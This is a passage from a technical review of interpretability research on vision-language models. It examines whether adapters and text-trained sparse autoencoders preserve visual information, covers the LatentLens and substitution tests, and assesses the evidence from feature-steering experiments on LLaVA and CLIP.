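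The three LLaVA-style models all had trained language models, so freezing alone doesn't explain the delay. Venhoff and colleagues point instead to the amount of multimodal training, which was over four trillion tokens for Qwen2.5-VL. Their study used classifiers rather than text dictionaries, so we don't know whether Qwen's early visual tokens consist of text features. This would be worth testing, because we would expect early recognition if they did.

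### An adapter that passes through shared features

VISTA adds a dictionary's error to the training of an ordinary adapter. *SAVERA*, which Shen, Shi and colleagues released in November 2026, instead puts the sparse features inside the adapter. It aims mainly to improve captions and answers, and only secondarily to help with interpretation. The adapter connects a frozen DINOv2 to a frozen Vicuna 7B and learns only from captioned images.

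Each patch token goes through an SAE encoder with 16,384 features, and a penalty pushes the number of active features toward 64. A small network then translates these features, and the same SAE encoder turns the result into a second set of sparse activations. A decoder converts these into the visual token for Vicuna. Captions also go through the same SAE encoder.

One of the two alignment losses pulls each image toward its own caption, much as in CLIP. The other works on single features, using the correlation $C_{kj}$, over many image-caption pairs, between feature k's response to the image and feature j's response to the caption. It pushes $C_{kk}$ toward 1 and the other correlations toward 0, so that a feature that responds to pictures of surfing also responds to captions about it. On new examples, $C_{kk}$ averaged 0.56 with both losses and 0.15 without them.

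Shen and colleagues then added a correction computed from the original visual features, the translated ones and the user's prompt. The table shows what each step contributed on COCO photographs. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people.

| Adapter | CIDEr | Captions that mention an absent object |
|---|---|---|
| Without sparse features | 0.456 | 18.5% |
| Shared sparse features | 0.462 | 17.9% |
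| With the two alignment losses | 0.501 | 13.7% |
| With the correction | 0.562 | 9.1% |

Sparsity by itself made almost no difference. This is mildly encouraging for interpretability, because passing the image through sparse features didn't hurt the captions. The gains over other adapters trained on the same captions came from aligning images with captions and from the correction. The full system reached 82.9% on POPE, compared with 66.8% for a LLaVA-style adapter trained the same way, but LLaVA-1.5 with its usual training scores 87%.

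Classifiers trained on the sparse features identified the spatial relation between objects with 76.1% accuracy before the translation and 65.5% after it. Recognizing, counting and locating objects also became harder. This is why the correction draws on the original visual features again.

Shen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the kind of control that the matching rate lacks. For each of 13 concepts, they chose four visual features by how strongly the features were associated with the concept in text, then changed those features' activations. This raised the share of Vicuna's captions that mentioned the object by 5.1 percentage points. The increase was 0.4 points when they shuffled the associations before choosing features, and 0.2 points when they chose features at random. The associations therefore carry information about what a feature does, although the effect is modest.

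Even in SAVERA, the final visual token $X_B + \Delta X$ is not a sparse sum, because $X_B$ comes from the decoder but the correction $\Delta X$ is a dense vector that no list of active features describes. The correction also depends on the prompt, so Vicuna receives different visual tokens for the same photograph when the question changes.

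## Is what the features miss lost, or only unread?

Venhoff and colleagues found that text dictionaries reconstruct visual tokens poorly in Gemma's early layers. The adapter may have discarded some of the image's information, in which case no method could recover it from the visual tokens. Or the information may be in the tokens, but in directions that the dictionary lacks. Or the dictionary may express it through features whose names don't mention it. The first problem calls for a better adapter, the second for a different dictionary, and the third for better names.

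We could test which explanation is right for any one property, such as which side of the plate the mug is on. We would train one simple classifier to detect the property from the patch tokens, a second from the visual tokens that leave the adapter, and a third from the dictionary's reconstructions of those tokens. If accuracy drops sharply after the adapter, the adapter has discarded the property or made it hard to read. If accuracy drops sharply only at the reconstructions, the dictionary can't express the property. If all three classifiers work but no active feature has a name related to sides, the names are at fault. Researchers have mostly made these comparisons separately and on different models, and they have studied the adapter most.

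### Does the adapter discard information?

*Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares image vectors before and after three adapters. LLaVA's adapter keeps all 576 tokens and widens each one, so it outputs four times as many numbers as it receives. Qwen2.5-VL's merges every four neighboring patches into one token and outputs 70% as many numbers as it receives. The adapter in Idefics2, another open model, compresses the image into 64 tokens and outputs 40% as many.

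Their first measure asks whether images keep the same neighbors. They average the tokens of each image into one vector and find the k most similar images before and after the adapter. For image x, the overlap is

$$R(x,k) = \frac{|N_{\text{before}}(x,k) \cap N_{\text{after}}(x,k)|}{k}$$

On three image collections, LLaVA and Idefics2 kept about half of the neighbors, and LLaVA's best result was 61.6% with k = 100. Qwen2.5-VL kept about a tenth.

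An image's nearest neighbor can change without any loss of information. Suppose image A is at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (0, 0.5), where the first number is size and the second is brightness. C is A's nearest neighbor. If an adapter multiplies brightness by ten, C moves to (0, 5) and B becomes the nearest, but dividing brightness by ten would restore the original positions.

Li and colleagues therefore also tested whether the neighbors were still useful on CUB, the collection of bird photographs. For each photograph, they checked whether the five nearest images included another bird of the same species. The table also shows the error from a reconstruction test on COCO photographs.

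| Model | Neighbors kept on CUB | Species found, before adapter | Species found, after adapter | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 40% | 21.8% | 17.2% | 0.087 |
| Idefics2 | 39% | 30.8% | 25.3% | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 11.7% | 26.4% | 1.069 |

Li and colleagues give LLaVA's decline as 41.4% in their text, but the figures in their table give 21%. Qwen2.5-VL lost nearly all its neighbors, yet found the right species more than twice as often. Li and colleagues suspect this is because its developers kept training the image encoder with the rest of the model, and because merging patches gives more meaningful vectors.

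Qwen's adapter can't have added information about the image, so it must have made existing information easier to use. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, use a measure that captures this difference. For a property Y, a representation Z and a family of classifiers $\mathcal{V}$, it is

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f(Z)(Y)\big]$$

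This is the lowest average loss that any classifier in the family can reach when it predicts Y from Z. If the family contains only linear classifiers, an adapter can lower this loss by moving a property into a direction that a linear classifier can read, or raise it by entangling the property with others.

By this standard, LLaVA's adapter loses little. Jing and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the vectors entering and leaving the adapter in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 96.2% on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, from 81.8% to 81.0% on CIFAR100, and from 72.0% to 70.8% on ImageNet.

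*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) did the same with finer distinctions and also looked at the model's written answers. The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

| Task | Classifier before adapter | Classifier after adapter | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, average of two sets | 98.0% | 97.5% | 93.6% |
| Bird species (CUB) | 92.2% | 87.3% | 34.6% |
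| Dog breeds | 91.9% | 88.7% | 19.9% |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% |

For birds, accuracy drops five points across the adapter and more than fifty across the language model. Retrieval on the same photographs got a fifth worse, so a classifier could still find most of what retrieval missed. A classifier on the language model's output scored 34.1%, no better than the written answer, so the model isn't simply failing to name species it can distinguish. Chandhok and colleagues point to the training data, since only 0.17% of LLaVA's 665,000 fine-tuning examples concern dog breeds.

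Both studies average the tokens of an image before training the classifier, which blurs where things are. So their results are weak evidence about whether the adapter preserves small details or positions.

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion for tasks such as judging depth and matching points between two pictures. Vision-language models fell almost to chance on these tasks, although the information remained accessible at every stage of the model. Fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning the image encoder or the adapter. A follow-up, *VLMs Need Words* (2026), found that models use visual information much better when they can attach a word to it. If so, a text dictionary may be worst at expressing the information that the language model uses least. A large unexplained part would then matter less for the model's current answers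 than for what it could learn to do.

### Reconstructing the patch tokens

The last column of the first table comes from a test that needs no labels. For each model, Li and colleagues trained a network to recover the original patch tokens from the adapter's output. A large error on a patch means the network couldn't recover it.

The vectors were first normalized with the dataset's mean and standard deviation, so a network that always output the average should have an error of about 1. LLaVA's error of 0.087 is therefore roughly comparable to an FVU of 9%. An error this low fits the design of LLaVA's adapter, which widens each token so much that even after the GELU there are many more numbers than are needed to recover the original ones. In principle, the patch token can almost certainly be recovered in full, so any loss for LLaVA reflects how hard it is to recover.

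Qwen2.5-VL's error of 1.069 is worse than always guessing the average, and it is identical to three decimals on all five image collections. The reconstruction network probably never learned to use its input, because the adapter's output helped to find bird species and so must contain some visual information. The error for Idefics2 is doubtful too. Both models' adapters change the number of tokens, so the reconstruction needed a transformer. When Li and colleagues tried a transformer on LLaVA, the error was 0.23 to 0.24, compared with 0.05 to 0.06 for a simpler network. They acknowledge that the test can't separate what the adapter lost from what the network failed to learn.

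Comparing images within one model is fairer. Li and colleagues scored captions with CIDEr and compared the quarter of COCO photographs with the highest reconstruction error to the quarter with the lowest. LLaVA's captions scored 74.0 on the high-error quarter and 87.0 on the low-error quarter, and Idefics2's scored 40.8 and 66.1. But across all images, the rank correlation between error and caption quality was only −0.08 for LLaVA and −0.21 for Idefics2.

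They also used VizWiz, a collection of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, in which annotators marked the region containing the answer. LLaVA was more often wrong when the error was high inside that region, and more often right when it was high elsewhere. Idefics2 was more often wrong when the error was high anywhere in the image, and for Qwen2.5-VL there was no clear relation. In one example, LLaVA answered 18 to the question "What is the fifth number?" The patches showing the correct digit, an 8, were among the ten with the highest error.

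Blurred or tiny digits would produce the same pattern if they were hard both to reconstruct and to read. LLaVA's results inside and outside the marked region are opposite, so the pattern can't be explained simply by some photographs being harder overall. Showing that the adapter causes the wrong answers would require restoring the missing detail and checking whether the answers improve.

### Reading a visual token through similar text

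Most of what simple classifiers can find therefore gets through LLaVA's adapter, so the dictionary or the names are more likely to be the reason for what the features miss. Krojer and colleagues provide evidence for this by describing visual tokens without a dictionary. Their method, LatentLens, compares each visual token with the vectors that the language model produces when it processes text, and finds the most similar ones.

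Two older methods work in much the same way but compare the token with other vectors. The embedding lens uses the language model's input word vectors, and the logit lens uses its output matrix. We can write all three as a score for each candidate description j,

$$s_j = f(h, r_j)$$

where h is the visual token, $r_j$ is a reference vector, and f is the cosine for LatentLens and the embedding lens and the dot product for the logit lens. The older lenses can return only single word pieces. They also use the same references at every layer, although the language model's vectors change a great deal from layer to layer.

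Krojer and colleagues built better references by running 2.99 million short descriptions from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs, through the language model. They stored up to 20 example vectors for each word piece at each of eight layers. LatentLens compares a visual token with all the stored vectors and returns the five with the highest cosine similarity. Each vector is returned with the phrase it came from, so a patch of a church tower might match the word "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

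GPT-5 then judged each token from its five words and the picture, with a box drawn around the token's patch and the eight surrounding patches. It counted a token as interpretable if at least one word named something visible in the box, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the picture. On 1,020 examples labelled by Krojer and colleagues, GPT-5 agreed with their labels 84.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68.

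The study covered 15 vision-language models. Six already existed, and the other nine each connect a frozen encoder (CLIP, DINOv2 or SigLIP) to a frozen language model (OLMo, Qwen2 or Llama 3) through an adapter trained for the study. Averaged over models and layers, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit lens. Among the existing models, the rate was 86% for Molmo-7B-D, 55 to 62% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and 33 to 35% for the larger LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

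Krojer and colleagues tried the Tuned Lens, which learns an adjustment to the logit lens for each layer, on four of their models. It raised the rate by two points on one and lowered it on the other three.

So an ordinary adapter's output contains information that the embedding lens misses. How much is less clear, because the judge was lenient. Krojer and colleagues also trained an adapter on a task that required no descriptions, in which the model had to answer "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was. The share of tokens judged interpretable fell by 34 points but was still 38%. The judge kept accepting the same few generic words, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". For an adapter that had barely begun to train, the share was about 12%. For the captioning models, testing how often the five words fit a patch from a different picture would show how much of the 68% comes from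 words that suit almost any photograph.

A fitting word also covers only part of a token. At layer 16, the cosine between a visual token and its nearest text vector was often around 0.15 to 0.2 or 0.35 to 0.4 in the models that combine CLIP with Llama 3 or Qwen2. Squaring the cosine gives the share of the token's squared length that lies along the text vector, so even a cosine of 0.4 leaves 84% outside that direction. The rest may include other properties of the patch. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) drew objects small enough to fit into a single patch. LLaVA-1.5 recognized six of them and also gave the right color and number for five of those six, whereas one word per token would have captured only one of these three properties.

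### When the vector is right and the label is wrong

LatentLens also provides a clear case of a wrong label. In a picture containing text, the patch showing the word "couch" has "couch" as its nearest neighbor, but the logit lens labels the same patch "potato". The logit lens shows which word the model would predict next, and "potato" often follows "couch", so the label is wrong even though the token holds the right information.

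A single word can also be right but too vague. Krojer and colleagues took 50 examples that the judge had accepted and checked whether adding the words before it in the phrase helped. The phrase described the patch better than the word alone in 64% of cases, made no difference in 28% and was misleading in 8%.

Dictionary features can suffer from the same problems, since many of their names are only a few words long and come from text. Comparing classifiers, as in the mug example, can show whether new names would be enough. For image encoders, Klotz and colleagues' results suggest that new names sometimes wouldn't be enough, because SAE features performed much worse than a classifier trained on the original vectors.

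### Visual tokens resemble text from the middle layers

Because LatentLens searches several layers at once, it also shows which layer's text vectors a visual token resembles most. For tokens that had just left the adapter, the nearest neighbors mostly came from middle layers, such as layers 8 to 16, although one would expect these tokens to resemble text at the input or in the first layers. With OLMo and SigLIP, most neighbors of input-level visual tokens came from layer 8. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the closest matches for visual tokens from every layer came from layer 16. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap and also found it in all six existing models, although for Qwen2-VL the leap was only to layer 4.

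Their explanation is that visual tokens reach the language model already processed. The language model takes several layers to compute what a word piece means in context, but the image encoder has already done similar processing on the image patches. In the frozen language models, a visual token's cosine similarity with its own starting vector often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers, while a text token's had often fallen below 0.4 by layer 4.

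This may also explain why Jing and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only 0.03 to 0.06 between LLaVA's projected image vectors and the word vectors of the matching captions. They concluded that the adapter aligns images with text less well than one would expect. But if the adapter maps images to representations like those in the middle layers, input word vectors are the wrong comparison.

Fan and colleagues tested this idea by retraining LLaVA-1.5 so that visual tokens skipped the early layers. Averaged over four groups of benchmarks, the ordinary model scored 52.7, compared with 53.3 when visual tokens entered at layer 5 and 51.3 when they entered at layer 10. Processing visual tokens in the early layers is therefore largely unnecessary. But they retrained the model for each entry point, so this doesn't prove that LLaVA's original adapter produces middle-layer vectors.

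Some layers' text vectors may also be close to any vector they are compared with. If all vectors at layer 16 share a large component and visual tokens share it too, layer 16 will be the closest match in every comparison, as it was for Qwen2 with SigLIP. Krojer and colleagues checked for a few dominant dimensions and found no systematic evidence of them. Subtracting each layer's average vector before comparing would be a more direct test.

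### Could the dictionary come from the wrong layer?

The middle-layer finding may explain why text dictionaries reconstruct visual tokens so poorly at the input even though the tokens are readable there. Venhoff and colleagues always used a dictionary trained on text from the same layer as the visual tokens. If visual tokens at layer 2 resemble text at layer 12, the layer 2 dictionary will lack the directions needed to reconstruct them, even if the tokens match the language model's concepts well.

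One can test this hypothesis with existing tools by applying Gemma Scope's middle-layer dictionaries to visual tokens straight from the adapter. If the hypothesis is right, FVU should be much lower than with the early dictionaries, few features should be active, and their names should fit the patches. Since LatentLens hasn't been applied to Gemma, it would be best to try all the dictionaries and compare how well they fit. As a control, one could give the same dictionaries random vectors with the same mean and correlations between dimensions as the visual tokens. If the dictionaries reconstruct those equally well, a low FVU would not be evidence about meaning.

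Existing results suggest that the choice of layer isn't the whole explanation. In frozen language models, visual tokens barely change on their way to the middle layers, so a dictionary from the same layer should work well once they get there. But for Gemma, the fit settled rather late, at around layer 18 of 26. For Llama, *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* found no good fit at any layer, yet LatentLens could interpret 62 to 77% of the visual tokens in two of its Llama 3 models.

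Vector length could account for this difference, because it doesn't affect the cosines that LatentLens uses. Krojer and colleagues found visual tokens with lengths above 100,000 in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but far smaller lengths in OLMo. The test should therefore scale visual tokens down to the typical length of text tokens at the dictionary's layer. If Llama's visual tokens still fit no layer's dictionary, they probably contain directions that text dictionaries lack.

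Rescaling is safe for this purpose because it changes only what the dictionary receives. Rescaling inside the model is riskier. When Fan and colleagues multiplied LLaVA's visual tokens by 0.01, the early layers began to change them much as they change text, but the model performed worse at understanding images. This scaling was drastic, leaving the tokens less than half as long as word vectors.

Even a positive result would show what the tokens resemble, not how the model uses them. Krojer and colleagues say they haven't studied whether their descriptions affect the model's behavior. A token could closely resemble "clocks" while the model's answer depends on some other part of the token.

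A multimodal dictionary removes the need to choose a layer. But when a text dictionary is trained further on visual tokens to make one, as Batra and colleagues did, its features rotate and their old names may no longer fit.

### How 95% of the variance can miss the point

Suppose every visual token in a set of pet photographs has the form

$$x = \mu + b\,u + s\,w$$

where μ is the average, u and w are directions of length one at right angles to each other, and b and s are independent. The number b measures something about the background, such as how bright it is, and has a variance of 19. The number s is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which are equally common, so its variance is 1. The background supplies 95% of the total variance and the difference between cats and dogs supplies 5%.

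A dictionary that contains u but not w reconstructs $\hat{x} = \mu + b\,u$. Its FVU is 1/20 = 0.05, which most papers would count as good. But a cat and a dog in front of equally bright backgrounds have the same reconstruction, so no classifier given only the reconstructions could tell them apart. A dictionary that contains only w fully preserves the distinction, even though its FVU is 0.95.

The problem is worse when the distinction is rare. Suppose only one patch in 100 shows a cat or a dog and s is zero everywhere else. The variance along w is then 0.01 out of 19.01, so a dictionary could have an FVU of 0.0005 and still lose the whole difference. Most things people ask about are this rare. For example, the label on a bottle may cover three patches in one photograph out of a thousand.

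Real visual tokens share a lot of structure. Fan and colleagues found that about 40% of the visual tokens entering LLaVA-1.5 are nearly the same in every picture. Removing the largest group of these, about 30% of all tokens, raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, whereas removing the same number of other tokens at random lowered it to 50.1. When repeated tokens lie far from the overall average, they add variance that an SAE can explain with a handful of features that carry no information about the picture.

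This may be why some dictionaries seem to need so few features. Zhao and colleagues report an FVU of 0.006 for Qwen3-VL-4B with only three active features per token, and 0.005 with six. Three concepts seem too few to describe nearly everything about a patch of an arbitrary photograph. The figures may also be reconstruction losses mislabelled as FVU. A training log for the same model, dataset and number of features (six) lists a reconstruction loss of 0.0045, with 93.9% of the variance explained. That would make the FVU about 0.06, more than ten times as high. Six features would still explain most of the variance, but we wouldn't know whether they capture the difference between a cat and a dog.

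### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

The language model's answers are a better guide to what a dictionary has missed. In a substitution test, researchers run the model as usual, replace the visual tokens at one layer with the dictionary's reconstructions, and let the remaining layers continue. For Q questions, with $P_q$ for the probabilities of the possible answers under the original tokens and $\hat{P}_q$ for those under the reconstructions, a natural measure is

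$$\Delta = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_q \,\|\, \hat{P}_q\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. In the pet example, a model that always identified the animal correctly would drop to chance accuracy (50%) with the first dictionary, but its answers about brightness wouldn't change. The divergence therefore measures an error by its effect on the answer, even if the error involves little variance.

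The clearest example for a vision-language model comes from Rajaram and colleagues, whose test on LLaVA-NeXT lowered accuracy only slightly when they replaced the visual tokens alone. They also report a measure called loss recovered. If L is the model's ordinary loss in predicting text, $\hat{L}$ the loss with reconstructions and $L_0$ the loss with all activations set to zero, it is

$$\frac{L_0 - \hat{L}}{L_0 - L}$$

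They describe their results as fairly competitive with those for text-only models. But setting activations to zero can damage a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison. Suppose the loss is 2.0 ordinarily, 2.4 with reconstructions and 6.0 with zeros. The dictionary then recovers 90% of the gap between the loss with zeros and the ordinary loss. If replacing every visual token with the average token gave a loss of 2.6, the dictionary would recover only a third of what the picture contributes.

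The choice of layer also matters. The test is weak after layer 12, where this model barely uses its visual tokens. The best place to run it is the adapter's output, because all the information about the image still has to pass through there. Rajaram and colleagues started later, at layer 8.

In a more recent substitution test, *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (Wu and Zhu, 2026) trained an SAE on the vector messages that one vision-language model sends to another, then replaced the messages with reconstructions from four active features per token. The reconstruction error was 1.2% of a message's length, and average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 49.85% to 49.77%.

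Scores on some tests changed more than the average. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.0% on one set of easy science questions and fell from 39.6% to 36.0% on HumanEval+, a programming test. The drop on HumanEval+ is only six of its 164 problems, and Wu and Zhu ran each condition once. They also didn't compare the messages with an empty or average message, so we can't tell how much the receiving model relied on them. The tasks are mostly text questions about mathematics, science and programming, so we can infer little about pictures from the result. Only 50 of the SAE's 4,096 features were ever active. Wu and Zhu say this could be due to a simple structure in the messages or a failure in training.

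Both studies report accuracy, which stays the same if a reconstruction turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones. Comparing the answers question by question would reveal these changes. The questions also need to depend on the picture and include fine details, since a model can often guess that a banana is yellow without seeing the picture.

A large change in the answers is not proof that the dictionary has lost information. The reconstructed tokens may be unlike anything the language model received in training, for example because they are too short, and the model may handle them badly even though a classifier could still find everything in them. One can check this by substituting the other half. With p for an original visual token, $\hat{p}$ for its reconstruction and $\bar{p}$ for the average token, the model receives

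$$\bar{p} + (p - \hat{p})$$

which contains only what the dictionary missed. If the model can still tell cats from dogs, then the missing part includes information that the model is able to use.

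## Does changing a feature change what the model says?

Replacing visual tokens with a dictionary's reconstructions changes every feature at once, so a different answer doesn't show which feature mattered. Researchers test individual features by steering: they change one feature while the model runs and compare the answers. This can show whether the feature affects the answer, which looking at the images that activate it can't. A feature may fire on every mug, but mugs usually stand on tables next to spoons and plates, and the model might recognize the mug from other features that fire on the same patches. All of these vary together in ordinary photographs, and steering can help separate their effects.

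One way is to add a multiple of the feature's decoder direction $d_k$ to the vector $x$, as Ferrando and colleagues did with a blank image. Another method, clamping, sets the feature's activation to a chosen value α and decodes the result. With $\hat{x}$ for the ordinary reconstruction, this gives

$$x' = \hat{x} + (\alpha - f_k(x))\,d_k$$

Replacing an activation vector $x$ with a reconstruction from edited SAE features also removes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and that alone can change the model's answer. Adding back the error $x - \hat{x}$, where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction before the edit, avoids this problem.

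If adding a large multiple of a feature's direction changes the answer, that direction can affect the output, but the model may normally use a different direction. Suppose a model tells cats from dogs by a visual token's value along the direction w, which is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature has the direction d = 0.3w + 0.95n, where n is a direction along which real tokens never vary. Adding 20d raises the value along w by 6, which is three times the natural gap between dogs and cats, so the model will call every dog a cat. We might think we had found the model's cat feature, although d points mostly along n.

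Setting α to zero is a better test of whether the model normally uses the feature, because it removes only what the token already contained. If the answer changes, the model probably relied on something in the feature's contribution. If it doesn't, the model may ignore the feature, or other features may provide the same information.

### Steering the image encoder

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, which introduced the monosemanticity score, also reports steering LLaVA-1.5 through its image encoder. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 features on the patch tokens that CLIP passes to the adapter. While LLaVA ran, they set one feature to the same value α on every patch token, decoded the modified features back into patch tokens, and passed those through the unchanged adapter and language model.

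In one example, they gave LLaVA a white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised a feature for pencils, the poem first took on attributes of pencils and eventually was only about pencils. They also lowered features for knives and laptops on photographs that contained these objects. As the knife feature was lowered, LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils and then left them out, while still describing the strawberries and the cutting board. This required negative values of α. SAE activations are never negative, so a negative value subtracts the feature's direction from every patch, including those without a knife, rather than just removing the feature where it was active.

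In a larger test, Pach and colleagues set a feature to 100 and asked LLaVA to name what the image shows in exactly one word. They then used CLIP to measure how similar the word was to the 16 images that most activate the feature. For comparison, the average CLIP similarity between an ImageNet picture and a class name is 0.185 when the name is random and 0.283 when it is correct.

| Input | Without steering | With steering |
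|---|---|---|
| White image, 1,000 features | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| 1,000 ImageNet pictures, 10 features | 0.211 | 0.263 |

Pach and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about 22%, which is the ratio of the raw scores for the white image. On a scale where a random name scores 0% and the right name scores 100%, steering raised the score from 28% to 76% for the white image and from 27% to 80% for the ImageNet pictures. So the effect of these features passes through the adapter and changes the words LLaVA chooses.

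Pach and colleagues used the first 1,000 features and the first 10, which all belong to the innermost block of the Matryoshka SAE. This block tends to capture general concepts, so these features are not typical of the dictionary, and the 94% outside the block may steer less well. Pach and colleagues also didn't compare the features with random directions of the same length. Because every patch received the same value, the test doesn't show whether LLaVA can use such a feature to tell where something is.

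Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, estimated what share of features can be steered at all. They worked with CLIP alone, without a language model. For each image i, CLIP assigns a probability $P_i(v)$ to each of 5,000 words v according to how well the word matches the image. They clamped a feature to a high value on all patches, which gave new probabilities $\tilde{P}_i(v)$, and averaged the squared change over the images:

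$$S_f = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\sum_{v}\big(\tilde{P}_i(v) - P_i(v)\big)^2$$

If steering spreads all the probability evenly over n words that had almost none before, the score is about 1/n. The cutoff for a steerable feature was 0.10, which corresponds to ten words.

At the last of CLIP's 12 layers, 1,322 of 12,000 features (11%) passed. About 100 of them moved all the probability to a single concept. A feature for dragons did this, while one for Apache helicopters spread the probability over related words such as "aircraft" and "rescue". Many other features had almost no effect or scattered the probability over hundreds of words. Joseph and colleagues suggest that these features may not matter to CLIP's output, may work only together with others, or may represent something that isn't in the word list.

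Joseph and colleagues also steered the individual numbers of CLIP's residual stream and found that a similar share of them passed. A quarter of the features reached about 550 words, and a quarter of the numbers reached about 50. Joseph and colleagues count this as a large advantage for SAEs, but the larger reach comes from the size of the dictionary. A quarter of the dictionary is about 12,000 features, or one word for every 22 features, while a quarter of the residual stream is only 192 numbers, or one word for every four numbers.

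Joseph and colleagues also removed features, which is closer to testing what CLIP normally uses. If someone writes "tiger" on a photograph of something else, CLIP often classifies it as a tiger. They looked for features that are more active on pictures with such writing, included others with similar directions, and set all 495 to zero. CLIP's accuracy on three collections of these pictures rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.7 percentage points. The features were already active before the change, so CLIP must have been using something in their combined contribution. Since all 495 were removed together, we don't know what any single one does.

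Removing features for blond hair had a smaller effect when CLIP classified photographs of celebrities by gender. Accuracy for the group it classified worst rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. Zeroing residual-stream values chosen by the same rule left that accuracy at 77.8%.

All these results concern CLIP's own classifications, which depend on the CLS token. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) also concerns CLIP's classifications, which it improved on three datasets by using SAEs to modify that token. LLaVA-1.5 discards the CLS token, so different features may affect its answers.

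### Clamping features in the language model

Zhang and colleagues clamped SAE features that they had named automatically, at layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B. They clamped each feature at every position in the sequence, so the change affected the words of the prompt as well as the visual tokens.

One feature responds to pictures of people eating and to the word "hungry" when it appears in an image. Clamping this feature at 50 turned a story about Alice and Bob into one about a greedy man who wanted as much money as possible. Another feature responds to chairs in pictures, and clamping it produced a story about a chairman. This suggests that its direction is connected to the word "chair" as well as to the object, since chairs and chairmen have little in common besides spelling. Both examples are evidence that visual features can influence text, but they provide little evidence about how the model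 uses an image, because the clamp acts directly on the positions from which the model writes.

Zhang and colleagues gave the model a white image, asked what it showed, and clamped 100 object features one at a time. Only 11 of them changed the answer. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the steered answers at 6.36 out of 10, compared with 2.02 for a random selection, but this score covers only selected cases. Zhang and colleagues point out that the effect depends heavily on the prompt and that other features may suppress it. The choice of layer 25 may also matter, since only seven layers follow it and a change has little room to spread.

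A feature with a good name may have no visible effect on the model's output when someone increases its activation. The name may still be right, but a few successful examples are weak evidence that changing other features in the dictionary will affect the output.

### Tracing an answer back to features

Instead of choosing a feature and looking for its effect, one can start from an answer and look for the features that produced it. Zhang and colleagues did this for a question that LLaVA-NeXT answered with "yes" when the right answer was "no". Let D be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", before the scores become probabilities. For feature j at token i, they define the influence as the change in D when the feature's activation $z_{ij}$ goes to zero:

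$$I_{ij} = D(z_{ij} \to 0) - D$$

A negative value means that the feature had supported "yes". Computing this exactly requires one run of the model for every active feature at every token. The 576 visual tokens for the whole picture have 256 active features each, so a single question would take about 147,000 runs. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate all the influences at once from the gradient:

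$$I_{ij} \approx -z_{ij}\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial z_{ij}}$$

This takes one forward and one backward pass. It assumes that a feature's effect shrinks in proportion to its activation. If either of two features were enough for a confident "yes", a small change in either would hardly affect D, so both would get an influence near zero even though the answer depends on them.

The model was given a map that doesn't show Bolivia and answered "yes" to a question about the country. The most influential image features were active on the map's legend and country names. "Bolivia" was the word in the question that contributed most to the answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model responded to the relevant parts of the map but based its answer on information learned in training.

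The experiment clamped a feature that responds to the word "Barcelona" on street signs, which was expected to direct the model towards text in the picture. The model then answered that it wasn't clear whether the map showed all of Bolivia. Clamping a feature for the word "Los" on traffic signs also removed the wrong "yes". These features have nothing to do with Bolivia, so any strong disturbance might have had the same effect, and the result doesn't confirm the attribution. One could check the attribution by zeroing the features on the word "Bolivia" and seeing whether the "yes" disappears.

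On 100 questions from the same benchmark, clamping a single feature improved nine answers, worsened two and left 89 the same. If each of the 11 changed answers were equally likely to be better or worse, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The method may help a little, but the evidence is weak.

### Editing one object in the picture

A better test of visual tokens is to change only those that cover one object. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* does this with VISTA, whose adapter learns to produce visual tokens that a text dictionary can reconstruct. If the feature "cat" means the same on visual tokens as in text, subtracting its direction from the patches that show a cat should remove the cat from the model's description. Adding the direction for "dog" should make the model describe a dog instead.

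Kravets and colleagues took 100 photographs from COCO in which the object covers 2–30% of the picture. They used COCO's boxes to find the object's patches, then added or subtracted 10 times the feature's direction at those patches in the first two or three layers of the language model. A judge model scored each edit 0 if it failed, 1 if it worked but the new description included other invented details, and 2 if it worked with no invented details. A replacement also counted as failed if the description still mentioned the original object.

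Two of the compared methods steer CLIP instead of the language model. One follows Pach and colleagues, and the other, PatchSAE, uses an SAE trained on CLIP's patch tokens. The table shows average scores, with Gemma 2 2B as the language model for VISTA and the ordinary adapters.

| Method | Encoder | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
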